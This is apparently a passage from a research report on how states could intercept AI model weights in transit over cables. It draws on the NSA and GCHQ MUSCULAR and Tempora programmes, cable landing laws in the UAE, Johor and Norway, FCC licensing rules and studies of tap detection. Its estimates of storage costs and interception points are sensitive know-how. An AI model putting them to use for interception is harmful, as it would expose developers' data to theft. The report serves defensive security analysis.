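Everything entered the buffer before anyone decided what to keep, so an analyst could go back for a transfer that had seemed unimportant at the time. An agency with a similar system could learn from the news that a company had launched a model abroad, then search the past few days' traffic for the model's transfer.

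The companies' unusual data formats did not protect them either. *New evidence surfaces that nsa and ghcq tapped into google and yahoo* (2013), a Verge report on further documents, describes Google data on an NSA server in a format used only on Google's internal network, and instructions for unpacking a format private to Yahoo. These documents are also the strongest evidence that the data came from inside the networks, since ordinary internet traffic would not have contained data in these formats. Reassembling a checkpoint from 156 files looks easier than unpacking them, especially if public software produced the files.

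How the agencies got in remains uncertain. The *Post* knew that the interception took place on British territory, but not the exact method. Perlroth and Markoff reported in the *New York Times* article *NSA may have tapped data on cables* that people familiar with the companies' infrastructure suspected the agencies had got in through the carriers' fibre between the data centres. Techdirt's *Was Level 3 The Weak Link* points to Level 3, which apparently supplied Google's cables. Level 3 replied that it complied with the laws of every country where it operated. *Süddeutsche Zeitung* had also named it as one of GCHQ's seven partner companies. This evidence suggests, but doesn't establish, that Level 3 provided the access for MUSCULAR.

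The official denials were narrower than they first appeared. Reason quotes Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, as saying on the day of the story that the agency did not have access to Google's or Yahoo's servers. He had not yet read the article, which concerned the links between data centres, not the servers. In a later statement, the NSA did not dispute the tap but said it was interested only in valid foreign intelligence targets and followed approved privacy procedures. Google and Yahoo said they had not given the government access, and Google's chief legal officer, David Drummond, objected to the interception of data from its "private fiber networks".

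The NSA could already legally require both companies to hand over material that matched its search terms, under a court-approved programme called PRISM. Tapping the links abroad came with looser rules and less oversight, and could be done without the companies' knowledge. A state that can legally demand a developer's data may still intercept it secretly.

Someone stealing model weights in transit would need to capture nearly all of one very large file, whereas the NSA was looking for a small number of useful messages in a large flow of traffic and could benefit even if it missed most of them. MUSCULAR copied whole flows, which suggests that capturing such a file was technically possible, but the leaked documents don't show how many packets it lost or whether it could reliably rebuild a file of several terabytes.

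### What Google and Yahoo changed

Google had begun to encrypt the links between its data centres before the public learned of MUSCULAR. Miller (2013) reported in *Google Boosting Encryption Between Data Centers* that the company already had a programme to encrypt more data in transit, and sped it up in June 2013 after the first Snowden stories. Google planned to encrypt data on its servers as well as on the fibre between them. Security experts said at the time that this would make spying harder but not impossible.

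By March 2014, Google encrypted every Gmail message moving between its data centres, according to its announcement *Staying at the forefront of email security and reliability* (Lidzborski, 2014). The announcement does not describe how Google protected other internal traffic. Yahoo had announced no plans to encrypt its links when the *Post* published its story. It promised to do so in November 2013 and finished on 31 March 2014, according to The Next Web's *Yahoo fully encrypts traffic between data centers* (2014).

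Yahoo completed the changes about five months after the revelation. Both companies already had the engineers and the money, but they had lacked a reason to think somebody was listening. Developers moving model weights today should know that somebody may be.

These are the companies' own accounts, and no comparable leak from after 2014 shows what the change did to MUSCULAR. Other NSA figures give a rough idea of encryption's effect. On one day in 2012, the agency collected 444,743 email address books from Yahoo and 33,697 from Gmail as they crossed the internet. Soltani (2014), in *Security at the Mercy of Advertising*, thought the gap made sense because Yahoo did not yet encrypt webmail connections by default. Google had done so since 2010.

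The difference is about thirteenfold, but this isn't a controlled comparison, since the two services had different users and may have sent address books at different rates. The NSA still obtained tens of thousands of address books a day from the service that encrypted by default, and the presentation doesn't explain how. Some may have come from connections that the encryption didn't cover, so they don't prove that the NSA had broken it.

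### What courts and reviewers confirmed

The Anderson review does not officially confirm the Snowden documents, though readers sometimes take it that way. Its annex summarises newspaper stories and the documents behind them, and Anderson says that it does not endorse their truth. The British government had neither confirmed nor denied any of the alleged practices except PRISM. When Anderson writes that MUSCULAR intercepted unencrypted data and sent 181 million records to the United States, he is repeating the allegation and adds no independent evidence for the number.

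In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2021 that Britain's former rules for bulk interception had violated the rights to privacy and free expression, partly because no independent body authorised the warrants. By then, the government had admitted that it intercepted communications in bulk, but it would neither confirm nor deny Tempora. The judgment therefore establishes that GCHQ copied traffic from cables under warrants, but it doesn't confirm the number of cables or the access points in the leaked lists.

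The American oversight board and the surveillance court had access to classified information and described the Upstream programme directly. In 2011, Judge Bates objected to the way the NSA handled purely domestic messages swept up with others, a decision Gellman and Soltani describe as ruling the programme illegal. The court approved revised rules soon afterwards. The ruling confirms that the collection existed and that the government defended it as lawful.

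MUSCULAR has never had this kind of confirmation, but there are good reasons to believe the central claim. The documents contained technical details that outsiders would have struggled to invent, two engineers with close ties to Google were furious when they saw the sketch, and the NSA did not deny the interception when it had the chance. The figure of 181,280,466 depends on a single internal count, so it is less certain than the tap's existence.

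### Russia and China

Most public evidence about Russia and China comes from the governments that monitor them, because nobody has leaked a collection of Russian or Chinese intelligence files comparable to Snowden's. Much of this evidence concerns ships and submarines near cables rather than interception itself.

In January 2025, the British defence secretary, John Healey, told Parliament that the Russian ship *Yantar* had been mapping the country's undersea infrastructure. A map of cables would help someone cut them, and perhaps tap them. Cawley's October 2026 report, *Russian boats spotted loitering over undersea cables connecting Europe and US*, covers only the boats' presence. A vessel that lingers over a cable may be surveying it, preparing to damage it or trying to cause alarm.

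*Who Repairs the Internet in Wartime?* (Nikolich and Gallo, 2026) describes a covert exercise in the Arctic in spring 2026, in which Russian deep-sea submersibles simulated deploying a weapon against the two cables that connect Svalbard to mainland Norway. Britain, Norway and the United States tracked and disrupted the exercise. Russia was practicing disabling the cables, and the exercise provides no evidence that it was reading their traffic. It does suggest that Russia can work on cables at depth, which a seabed tap would also require.

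Cutting a cable could still affect interception indirectly, because operators reroute a failed cable's traffic over spare capacity on other routes. If a developer had chosen a route because of the countries it passed through, its data might then pass through a different country.

The main seabed concern involving China is repair ships. According to Nikolich and Gallo, about 22 ships in the world can repair submarine cables, and accidents and other faults damage cables 150 to 200 times a year. Repairs in one large Pacific zone depend on three operators, including S.B. Submarine Systems, a Shanghai-based company under majority Chinese state control that has repaired cables belonging to Google and Meta. US officials have warned about the security risk.

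A repair crew raises the cable and joins new sections into it, which gives the crew a chance to tamper with it that a passing ship lacks. The public warnings establish only that this opportunity exists. Nikolich and Gallo mainly worry that China could refuse to carry out repairs in a war, which would threaten the availability of data rather than its secrecy.

The Salt Typhoon hacks are much stronger evidence of Chinese interception, although they happened on land. Salt Typhoon is security researchers' name for a group that broke into telecoms companies in the United States and elsewhere. In November 2024, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA attributed the campaign to China. They said the hackers had stolen customers' call records, copied information connected with court-ordered wiretaps, and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government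 or politics. China denied involvement.

In August 2025, agencies from the United States and a dozen other countries added that the hackers had targeted the large routers at the core of carriers' networks and altered them to keep their access. Choosing a friendly host state therefore wouldn't remove the risk of interception, because hackers can use a carrier's network to intercept traffic without the carrier's knowledge, even when the government is trying to keep them out.

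The agencies described the theft of selected records and communications rather than the copying of whole backbone links. An intruder copying a link from inside a hacked router has to send the copy somewhere, and a second stream of 400 Gb/s would be hard to hide. A single model would be easier to send. If the intruder could first store the trillion-parameter model's weights, sending them at 1 Gb/s would take about four and a half hours. Whether the carrier would notice depends on how closely it watches its traffic.

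### Interception of AI weights

The programmes described here collected emails, calls, text messages and military communications. None of the accounts of them mentions AI weights or training checkpoints. This is to be expected for the older programmes, because Ivy Bells ended decades before large language models existed, and the Snowden documents date from 2013 or earlier, when few model files would have been worth intercepting.

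A lack of more recent public reports wouldn't prove much either. Passive interception leaves the file intact, so the developer may not notice it. Google said it was not aware that its links were being intercepted, and the public learned of MUSCULAR only because Snowden took the documents. Ivy Bells ran for about a decade before a spy betrayed it. If a developer did discover a theft, it might keep quiet to protect its business or because a government asked it to.

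A state could also use stolen weights without revealing the theft. It could run the model on its own computers for research or intelligence work, while the developer kept its copy and continued to serve customers without interruption. If the state had recorded an encrypted transfer but did not yet have the key, it would have no working copy for anyone to find.

The absence of reports should change someone's estimate only a little. If they think there is a 20% chance that a state has already taken valuable weights from a cable, and a 10% chance that such a theft would have become public by now, a thorough search that finds no report should lower their estimate to about 18%. Even if half of such thefts became public, it would fall only to 11%. These starting figures are arbitrary. The absence of reports also gives no reason to raise the estimate, so someone who began by thinking the theft unlikely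 should still think so.

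## Ownership records and law: who controls landing points and dedicated links

Cable owners announce most of their landing points, and many governments publish their interception laws. This makes it easier to establish which states could copy AI weights from a cable than whether any of them has done so.

### What a landing point gives a state

A submarine cable typically comes ashore at a manhole near the beach and runs on to a landing station. The signal stays light until the submarine line terminal equipment converts it into electrical signals for networks on land. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses cables that land in the United States. According to the FCC's *Accelerating Submarine Cable Deployment* (2026), a draft of rules it adopted that June, terminal equipment may now be in a data centre well inland. The state has jurisdiction over the stretch from the beach to that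 building.

The simplest option for a state is to send people into a landing station. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that landing stations are much easier to reach than cables on the seabed, and that many are in remote places with weak physical security. Because these stations are remote, their operators often manage the equipment from elsewhere or rely on outside contractors. A state may therefore be able to gain access to the equipment through a maintenance company without anyone entering the station.

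A state can also attach conditions to the licence a cable needs to land, such as requiring a local partner or equipment for lawful interception. The operator has to keep the government satisfied to stay in business, and in many countries the government is also its largest shareholder.

A state that orders an operator to intercept traffic can also forbid it to tell anyone. Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, for example, an operator that reveals an interception warrant without permission commits a crime. A contract that requires the operator to warn its customers about interception is of little use in such a country.

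All of this gives the state a copy of the traffic. If the developer encrypted the weights on its own equipment, the state must also compel someone who holds the key. A state that hosts the data centre may well find that person within its borders, because the data centre has to decrypt the model to run it, but a state that the traffic only passes through often cannot.

### Three destinations compared

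The United Arab Emirates (UAE), the Malaysian state of Johor and Norway have all attracted large AI data centres. The table shows the main routes and the most relevant published laws. A developer would still have to ask its carrier which route its traffic takes.

| | UAE | Johor, Malaysia | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main routes | AAE-1, SEA-ME-WE 4 and 5, IMEWE and EIG cables, all landing at Fujairah | Land fibre to Singapore; ASE cable at Mersing | Havfrue cable at Kristiansand; NO-UK cable near Stavanger; land fibre to Sweden |
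| Local operators | e& and du | Telekom Malaysia and private carriers | Bulk, Altibox and Telenor |
| Owners | A federal fund has 60% of e& and about half of du | State-linked funds have the largest stakes in Telekom Malaysia | Bulk is private; municipalities own Altibox's parent; the state has a majority of Telenor |
| Third countries on the way to the US | Egypt, then France or Britain; or India and Singapore | Singapore, then possibly Indonesia or Japan | Possibly none by Havfrue; otherwise Sweden, Denmark or Britain |
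| Interception | Prosecutors can authorise monitoring; powers of the security service are less public | Prosecutors can authorise interception; senior police can act first in urgent security cases | Military intelligence can collect cross-border traffic under court control |
| Encryption | Legal for business; using a VPN to commit or hide a crime is an offence | Investigators can demand passwords and decryption codes | Legal; police searching a computer system can demand access information |

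### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE's largest AI project is a campus in Abu Dhabi built by G42, a company whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the country's national security adviser. The main international cables land on the other coast, at Fujairah, and e& or du must carry the traffic across the country. The government therefore has influence over the landing station, the land fibre and the data centre.

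The usual route for traffic to Europe runs up the Red Sea and overland across Egypt, where the mostly state-owned Telecom Egypt provides the crossing. The EIG cable ends at Bude in Cornwall, the site of GCHQ's main cable-monitoring station. A developer can't count on any one route. In September 2025, damage near Jeddah cut SEA-ME-WE 4 and IMEWE, and Microsoft had to reroute some of its cloud traffic.

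Emirati law does not prohibit companies from encrypting their own links, but in 2010 the regulator showed how it could use its licensing power against encryption. It announced that it would suspend BlackBerry's messaging, email and web services because the encrypted data went straight to servers abroad, out of reach of local law. Three days before the deadline, it dropped the plan and said the services now complied. Neither the regulator nor BlackBerry's maker disclosed what had changed. A developer that relied on its own encryptors could face the same kind of demand after it had built the data centre.

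### Johor

Much of the international traffic from Johor's data centres goes first to nearby Singapore over land fibre, which puts it within reach of both Malaysian and Singaporean law. Malaysia's Communications and Multimedia Act lets the public prosecutor authorise interception, and a minister can require carriers to install the capability for it. An investigator entitled to search a computer can also demand the decryption codes. Singapore's Criminal Procedure Code gives police similar access to decryption information if the public prosecutor authorises it. Temasek, a Singaporean state investment company, owns about half of Singtel, the country's largest carrier.

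Older cable routes from Singapore to the United States passed through Hong Kong and Japan because, as Salgado explains in *Undersea Cables, Hyperscalers, and National Security*, cables could not yet span longer distances. Newer cables run through the Java Sea and connect the United States directly with Singapore and Indonesia. The ASE cable at Mersing also offers a route to Japan that avoids Singapore. It has a branch to Hong Kong, but on many cables some fibres pass the seabed junction without following the branch ashore, so the developer has to find out where its own fibre goes.

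### Norway

Norway has the most detailed published rules of the three. The Intelligence Service Act of 2020 requires carriers to give military intelligence access to cross-border communications. The service can store metadata in bulk for up to 18 months, but needs court approval to search it or to collect the content of particular communications. The metadata might still reveal that a developer sends several terabytes to a particular data centre every few weeks, and the service could then apply to the court to record the next transfer.

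Norway also has the best chance of a direct route. The Havfrue cable connects Kristiansand with New Jersey, and some of its fibres can bypass its landings in Denmark and Ireland. But Nscale and Aker chose a site near Narvik, close to the Swedish border and more than 1,000 km north of Kristiansand, for the large AI data centre they announced in 2025. Traffic from there has to travel most of the length of Norway or go through Sweden to reach Havfrue.

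The UAE and Malaysia have not published a comparable law on bulk collection from cables, but this doesn't mean they collect less. Britain ran Tempora for years before it admitted to intercepting communications in bulk.

### States that the traffic passes through

Under the Investigatory Powers Act, a British minister can issue a warrant, with a senior judge's approval, for the bulk interception of communications that people abroad send or receive. The government can also order a telecoms operator to maintain the ability to remove encryption that the operator applied. That power would cover a carrier's encryption on a leased link, but not a developer's own encryption unless the developer also counted as an operator. The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 lets the authorities demand a key from whoever has it. Refusal can lead to up to two years in prison, or five in a national security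 case.

Sweden requires the owners of cables that cross its border to deliver the signals to handover points. Its signals intelligence agency, the FRA, can search them there with permission from a special court. A transfer that took the Swedish route between Narvik and Kristiansand would cross that border twice, though it started and ended in Norway. In 2021, the European Court of Human Rights found that Sweden's system violated the right to privacy, partly because Swedish law did not require the FRA to consider people's privacy before sharing material with foreign partners. A developer would therefore have to consider Sweden's partners too, as it would with Denmark's.

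In China, three state-owned carriers run the international gateways. The National Intelligence Law requires organisations to assist intelligence work and keep it secret, and the Counterterrorism Law requires telecoms companies to help with decryption. China can also draw traffic towards its landing stations. Salgado reports that companies seeking permits to lay cables through the South China Sea may have to take a Chinese carrier as a co-owner and add a landing in mainland China or Hong Kong. Google, Meta and others chose routes through the Java Sea partly to avoid these conditions.

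To judge whether a state could read a model in transit, a developer has to ask the same questions about every country, not just China: whether the signal comes ashore there, whether the government can compel the company that handles it, whether anyone within the government's reach has the key, and whether that person may warn the developer. Britain, Sweden and Norway can all copy traffic that lands on their territory and compel carriers to help. Their courts and published limits make abuse less likely and give a developer some chance of a remedy, but they don't make the signal harder to copy. A government could also argue that a model with strong hacking abilities was a legitimate national security target.

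A host state also has reasons not to interfere with the traffic. The UAE wants to become a centre for AI computing, and it could lose most of its foreign customers if a theft were proven. That risk deters seizing equipment, which the developer would notice at once, much more strongly than it deters passive interception, which the developer might never discover.

### What a dedicated link removes

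Dedicated links reduce the number of companies that handle the traffic. How far they do so depends mostly on who runs the terminal equipment.

| What the developer has | Whom it removes | Who remains |
|---|---|---|
| A leased wavelength | Other customers using the same channel | The terminal equipment's operator, the cable owner, landing-station staff, land carriers, repair crews and the states at the landings |
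| A fibre pair with its own terminal equipment | Other customers on the fibre and the outside operator of the terminal equipment | The cable owner, landing-station staff, equipment suppliers, land carriers, repair crews and the same states |
| A whole cable | The outside cable owner and any co-owners | Landing partners, installers, suppliers, contractors, repair crews and the same states |

The seller of a leased wavelength provides "lit" capacity and normally runs the equipment at both ends. A fibre pair usually comes "dark", meaning the customer supplies the equipment that sends light through it. According to the FCC's draft, rights to dark fibre last 10 to 20 years, and the holder controls the monitoring and routing of its traffic. As a middle option, a customer can buy a band of wavelengths within a shared fibre, attach its own terminal equipment and use the band as a "virtual fibre pair".

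In January 2026, the AI developer Anthropic warned the FCC that whoever runs the terminal equipment might be able to get keys or decrypted traffic even on an encrypted link. It argued that data-centre links commonly use a form of encryption that protects data only between the two sets of terminal equipment. The International Connectivity Coalition, an industry group, replied that Anthropic's filing contained technical errors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Gets Subsea Cable Security Wrong, Coalition Tells FCC* (2026).

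Anthropic's warning is sound for a customer that leaves encryption to the company running the terminal equipment. It does not apply in the same way to a developer with an inline encryptor at its own site, because the terminal equipment receives only encrypted data. Such a developer gains much less secrecy from upgrading from a wavelength to a fibre pair.

Outside companies can have access to equipment they do not own. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies notes that they may supply software updates, run diagnostics or manage the network remotely. Even a trustworthy owner is therefore exposed if one of these companies cannot be trusted.

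A dedicated link also has the disadvantage of making the developer's traffic easier to identify. It carries only one customer's traffic, so a state that finds the fibre knows whose traffic it has, without having to pick it out of a large flow as it would on a shared link. The NSA and GCHQ exploited this kind of private link in MUSCULAR.

The best security argument for a dedicated link is that it gives the developer control over the route. Shared traffic can move from one cable to another without the customer's knowledge. A developer with its own fibre pair knows where the pair lands and can choose a cable that lands in fewer countries, although the pair must still land at both ends.

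### Cables owned by Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft

The large technology companies started out as customers of telecoms carriers. In 2016, internet carriers still accounted for most of the demand for international capacity, according to TeleGeography figures in the FCC draft. By 2020, Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft used two-thirds of international capacity. Salgado cites an estimate that they had invested more than $20 billion in cables by 2021.

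Salgado, formerly a senior security lawyer at Google, gives mainly commercial reasons for the change. The carriers' cables connected big cities, while the companies' data centres were often in remote areas with cheap cooling. Extra capacity could take months to negotiate, and many of the cables were old and slow. New routes also reduced the damage a single cut could do. Salgado thinks the companies' experience has made cable networks far more secure, but much of the evidence concerns reliability rather than the secrecy of traffic. Help Net Security's *Submarine cables move to the center of critical infrastructure security debate* summarises interviews with industry executives, who described the cloud companies as partners, competitors and sometimes direct owners.

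A cable described as owned by a technology company may have other owners too. Google built the Grace Hopper cable for itself, and Amazon has announced Fastnet as its first cable without partners. But Meta and Microsoft share Marea, which runs between Virginia and Spain, with the Spanish infrastructure company Telxius. Meta's partners in 2Africa, which circles Africa, include China Mobile International, part of a Chinese state-owned group. Contracts and separate fibre pairs can keep co-owners out of each other's traffic, but a developer has to check who runs the shared parts.

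Even a cable's sole owner depends on others to build it. Stronge says four companies install nearly all submarine cables: SubCom of the United States, ASN of France, NEC of Japan and HMN Tech of China. The United States has worked hard to keep HMN Tech out of major projects. CNA's *Why the next US-China battleground lies beneath the sea* reports that HMN Tech was expected to build SeaMeWe-6, a 21,700 km cable from Singapore to France, until American lobbying helped SubCom win the contract. Stronge says he lacks the data to judge whether HMN Tech was a serious threat to American users. The cable still had to land in Asia, the Middle East and Europe after the change of builder.

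Google's Grace Hopper cable and the carriers' EIG cable both land at Bude in Britain. Google decides who may use Grace Hopper, but British interception law applies to both cables regardless of who owns them.

Most AI developers don't own cables. If a developer rents computing from Amazon or Microsoft, the cloud company may be able to carry the model's weights over a private network. One company then handles the weights instead of several carriers, and the developer probably already trusts that company with the unencrypted model.

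### American licence rules

The FCC has twice tightened its rules on who may own and equip cables. In August 2025, it adopted its first full update in 25 years. Anyone who controls a landing station in the United States needs a licence, as does anyone who owns at least 5% of a cable and uses its American landing. The FCC now presumes it will refuse certain applicants controlled by a "foreign adversary", a category that includes China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela's Maduro government. It also placed limits on leasing capacity to such companies, banned equipment on its list of national security risks, and required plans for physical and digital security.

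The second set of rules covers terminal equipment. A company could buy dark fibre in someone else's cable, attach its own equipment and effectively run its own connection to the United States without a licence. In June 2026, the FCC voted to license the owners and operators of this equipment, which it described as one of the most vulnerable parts of a cable network (FCC, 2026). Most receive a blanket licence without applying, but companies under adversary control do not qualify. All licensees must have security plans.

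Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Establishes New Submarine Cable Licensing Requirements, Seeks Comment on Additional Measures* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out the other changes. Cable licensees may not use major equipment that an adversary-controlled company designed or made, or hire service providers that can access the cable from an adversary country. Applicants that meet ten security standards can normally avoid a review by "Team Telecom", a group led by the Justice, Defense and Homeland Security departments. The standards include reporting security incidents within 72 hours and keeping the cable from connecting directly to one that lands in an adversary country.

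The rules took effect on 25 September 2026, but the FCC (2026) postponed many provisions indefinitely when it published them. The postponed provisions include the section that, in the draft, contains the licensing requirement for owners of terminal equipment.

### The industry's objections

Cable and technology companies mainly object that the FCC has exceeded its authority. The Cable Landing License Act of 1921 requires a licence to "land or operate" a cable, and Microsoft, the trade association INCOMPAS and others argue that someone with equipment at one end does neither. In response, the FCC cited a 1921 dictionary that defines "operate" as causing something to perform work. A fibre carries no communications without terminal equipment, so the FCC concluded that whoever runs the equipment operates the cable.

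The companies also say that the risk is small. The International Connectivity Coalition told the FCC that customers' terminal equipment is separate from the rest of the cable and can affect only their own traffic. This reasonably answers the fear that one customer will disrupt or spy on another. It is less reassuring to a developer that leases a wavelength, because the equipment owner's "own traffic" then includes the developer's model.

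Others accept some oversight but want less of it. INCOMPAS proposed that owners of terminal equipment only have to notify the FCC, which rejected the idea as hard to enforce. In August 2026, INCOMPAS (2026) urged the FCC to finish its planned survey of who owns the equipment before adding requirements, and not to make cable owners police their customers. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, by contrast, thinks cable owners should write security standards into contracts with everyone who can access the equipment, because the FCC learns little about who has that access from a blanket licence.

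Salgado, writing before either set of rules, warned that slow, unpredictable licensing discouraged companies from building new cables, and that Team Telecom used the process to impose unrelated conditions. The ten-standard shortcut partly addresses this complaint. But Greenberg Traurig expects the new rules to favour owners with simple, stable structures, which may put cables with many partners at a disadvantage.

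### Landing points the rules cannot reach

The FCC has authority over a cable only if it lands in the United States. Havfrue lands there, so its owners need an American licence. The cables at Fujairah, the land fibre from Johor to Singapore and the NO-UK cable don't reach the United States. An American developer could therefore send weights to Europe over a licensed cable and then on to the UAE over one that the FCC cannot regulate.

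If a cable lands in the United States, some US rules also apply to the parts of it abroad. The equipment ban covers the whole system, including the far end, and the owners of terminal equipment must report each year if the cable also lands in a country on the US adversary list. The UAE, Malaysia, Norway, Britain and Sweden are not on that list, so a landing in any of them does not trigger the report. None of these rules prevents a foreign government from entering a landing station in its own country or serving an order on the local operator.

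The same limit applies to the data centre at the end of the route. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, note that American regulators have no jurisdiction over most of the new facilities abroad, where American and Chinese companies may rent space in the same building. A US rule issued in January 2025 would have restricted where companies could store model weights and required particular safeguards, but Shah and Feldman describe it as effectively dead.

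## Engineering measurements: capturing a fibre's traffic and detecting a tap

A government that can enter a landing station still has to copy the light and store the data, but both are fairly easy on land. Copying the light is much harder at sea, and researchers have begun to test instruments that might detect it.

### Copying light ashore and at sea

Technicians in a landing station routinely connect and disconnect fibres, and ordinary network hardware can duplicate the electrical signals that leave the terminal equipment. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lists espionage among the threats to these stations. Bryan (2025) reports in *Cybersecurity Challenges in Submarine Cable Systems* that Ferris Adi, the security chief of a cable company, is similarly concerned about attackers tampering with the path of the light there.

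An interceptor does not need much of the light, because optical receivers already work with faint signals. *Distributed Fiber Monitoring on a Coherent DSP ASIC* (Sasai, Nakajima and colleagues, 2026) describes a test link whose fibre lost 0.186 decibels (dB) per kilometre. About 4% of the light remained after 75 km, where an amplifier restored its power.

The light in a fibre is much harder to reach on the seabed. The diagram in Surf Wiki's *Submarine communications cable* shows the fibres in petroleum jelly inside a copper or aluminium tube, surrounded by layers of plastic, aluminium and steel wire. Mike Cherney of the *Wall Street Journal*, in an article carried by Mint, writes that even armoured cables are only about as thick as a ping-pong ball. The armour and the burial near the shore are meant to protect the cable from anchors and fishing gear, but they also slow down anyone trying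 to open it.

The metal around the fibres usually carries power to the repeaters, at several thousand volts on a long cable. Anyone who opens a working cable risks electrocution, and a short circuit could shut the cable down and alert its owner. An interceptor has to reach the glass because no useful signal escapes from an intact cable.

Ordinary repairs suggest how difficult it would be to tap a cable on the seabed. TeleGeography describes technicians working in a sterile room aboard a ship, where they fuse each fibre separately to join in a new section of cable. A secret tap would require comparably delicate work without an outage that the owner could notice, and whoever installed it would still have to get the data home. A state with access to a landing station has little reason to attempt this, so a seabed tap makes more sense for a state that has no access to either end.

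### Storing the traffic

A full 400 Gb/s wavelength carries 50 gigabytes a second, or 4.3 petabytes a day. According to press reports in 2013, GCHQ had tapped about 200 links of 10 Gb/s each for Tempora, which together would carry about 22 petabytes a day if full. A modern fibre pair can carry about 20 Tb/s in each direction, equivalent to 50 wavelengths of 400 Gb/s.

The table shows what it would take to store all the traffic travelling in one direction on each link. The cost assumes disks at $20 a terabyte and leaves out servers, electricity and spare copies.

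| What the state records | Data per day | Data per year | Disks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 400 Gb/s wavelength | 4.3 petabytes | 1.6 exabytes | $32 million |
| 200 links at 10 Gb/s | 22 petabytes | 7.9 exabytes | $158 million |
| One 20 Tb/s fibre pair | 216 petabytes | 79 exabytes | $1.6 billion |

A state could therefore afford to store a year of traffic from one wavelength, though this would cost more than the $10 million RAND allows for an OC4 operation. Storing a year of traffic from a full fibre pair would cost more than the $1 billion RAND allows for OC5. A cable with 16 such pairs carries about 3.5 exabytes a day in each direction, 800 times as much as the single wavelength. A state tapping a shared cable has to filter the traffic and discard most of it, as GCHQ did, and it might discard the model.

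A dedicated wavelength removes much of this problem, because a state with the carrier's help can ignore the other 49 wavelengths in the fibre. If it also knows that the developer uses the wavelength for checkpoints, it can save every large transfer. Disk space for the trillion-parameter model's 2 TB of weights costs about $40, and space for ninety daily checkpoints of 14 TB each would cost about $25,000.

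The developer could raise the state's costs by filling the link's idle time with encrypted dummy data, which would cost the developer little because it has already paid for the capacity. If the state couldn't tell when a transfer began or ended, it would have to store all 4.3 petabytes a day. A state that badly wants the model could still afford the $32 million a year this would cost.

### Measuring lost light

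Researchers have tested several ways of detecting a tap or the activity around one. Their tests on imitation taps took place on land. Those on submarine cables looked for natural movements, ships or the condition of the cable.

| Method | Where researchers tested it | Smallest disturbance detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reflectometer | Short laboratory fibres | None; it missed losses of up to 10% | Not reported |
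| Brillouin scattering | A few metres of laboratory fibre | 1% loss of light | Not reported |
| Power profile from received data | Test links of up to 1,005 km; installed fibre | 0.77 dB (16%) loss in an earlier experiment | Not reported |
| Continuous repeater monitoring | Transatlantic cable carrying data | No tap attempted | Not reported |
| Polarization classifier | Unused Irish fibre; live Dublin network | Imitated tap of unstated strength | 2.4% to 3.9% of undisturbed readings |
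| Polarization from a cable's own receiver | Pacific cable carrying data | Earthquakes and sea swell | Not reported |
| Acoustic sensing | 28 km cable in the North Sea | Ships, at a 1,000 m threshold | Only a combined score for misses and false alarms |

A tap that diverts light leaves less of it in the fibre. Engineers commonly look for such losses with an optical time-domain reflectometer (OTDR), which sends a short pulse and measures the faint light that the glass scatters back. A sudden drop in the returning light marks a loss, which engineers can locate from the time the light took to return.

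Long submarine cables complicate this method because their repeaters block light travelling backwards, so manufacturers build a return path into each repeater. *Advanced Distributed Submarine Cable Monitoring and Environmental Sensing* (Mazur, Fontaine and colleagues, 2023) explains that operators usually send pulses to check the repeaters or locate a break. Strong pulses would interfere with customers' data, while weak ones need long averaging. The readings are good enough to find a failing repeater but too slow to monitor the whole cable continuously.

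Mazur and colleagues, from Nokia Bell Labs and American research institutions, instead tried a steady probe signal at a wavelength outside the data channels. They monitored all of the roughly 80 repeaters on a transatlantic cable at once, and each repeater's reflection was about 1,000 times as strong as the noise. Averaging for a minute also revealed features between the repeaters. The instrument could measure neighbouring repeaters moving relative to each other, perhaps because of currents or changes in temperature. This is good evidence that an operator could monitor an entire ocean cable while it carries data. But the team did not insert a tap, so the trial does not establish how small a loss the system could detect.

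In *Eavesdropper localization for quantum and classical channels via nonlinear scattering* (2023), Popp, Sedlmeir and colleagues imitated taps, but only on short laboratory fibres. They sent laser beams through the fibre from both ends and adjusted them to create a sound wave in the glass at one spot about 3 cm long. By moving the spot, they mapped how the glass responded along the fibre. They located a bend that leaked 1% of the light and a commercial splitter that diverted the same share.

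For comparison, the team tested a commercial OTDR on bends and splitters that removed 1%, 5% and 10% of the light. It showed no clear sign of any of them. The team used very short pulses, which locate a loss precisely but return little light. Longer pulses can often reveal smaller losses, so another OTDR test might detect a 10% tap.

Popp and colleagues' method also distinguished supposedly identical fibres from three manufacturers, and it detected a 6 cm piece of one fibre spliced into another. An operator might use it to check whether a repair crew had added an unexpected section. But it needs light travelling in both directions through the same fibre, which the repeaters on an ocean cable would block.

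The weaker a tap is, the longer it takes to find. Adhikari and Nötzel (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Eavesdropper Detection in Optical Fiber via Stimulated Brillouin Scattering*, calculated how many measurements, *k*, this kind of sensing would need. For a weak tap, their result simplifies to:

k ≈ K / ρ²

Here ρ is the fraction of the light that the tap takes. *K* depends on the strength of the probe, the losses in the fibre and how large a chance of missing a tap the operator will accept. Detecting a 1% tap takes 100 times as many measurements as detecting a 10% tap, so 100 times as much data passes the tap before the alarm. If the operator could find a 10% tap in one second, finding a 1% tap would take 100 seconds, long enough for the trillion-parameter model to cross a 400 Gb/s link twice. The delay matters less if the state installed the tap days before the transfer. These results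 come from theory, and a real instrument would probably do worse.

Sasai and colleagues measured the light without a separate probe. Bright light slightly distorts its own signal as it passes through glass, and the signal keeps changing shape because its colours travel at slightly different speeds. The pattern of distortion therefore depends on where in the fibre it occurs. Their receiver separated these patterns and calculated the power every 2.1 km along the link.

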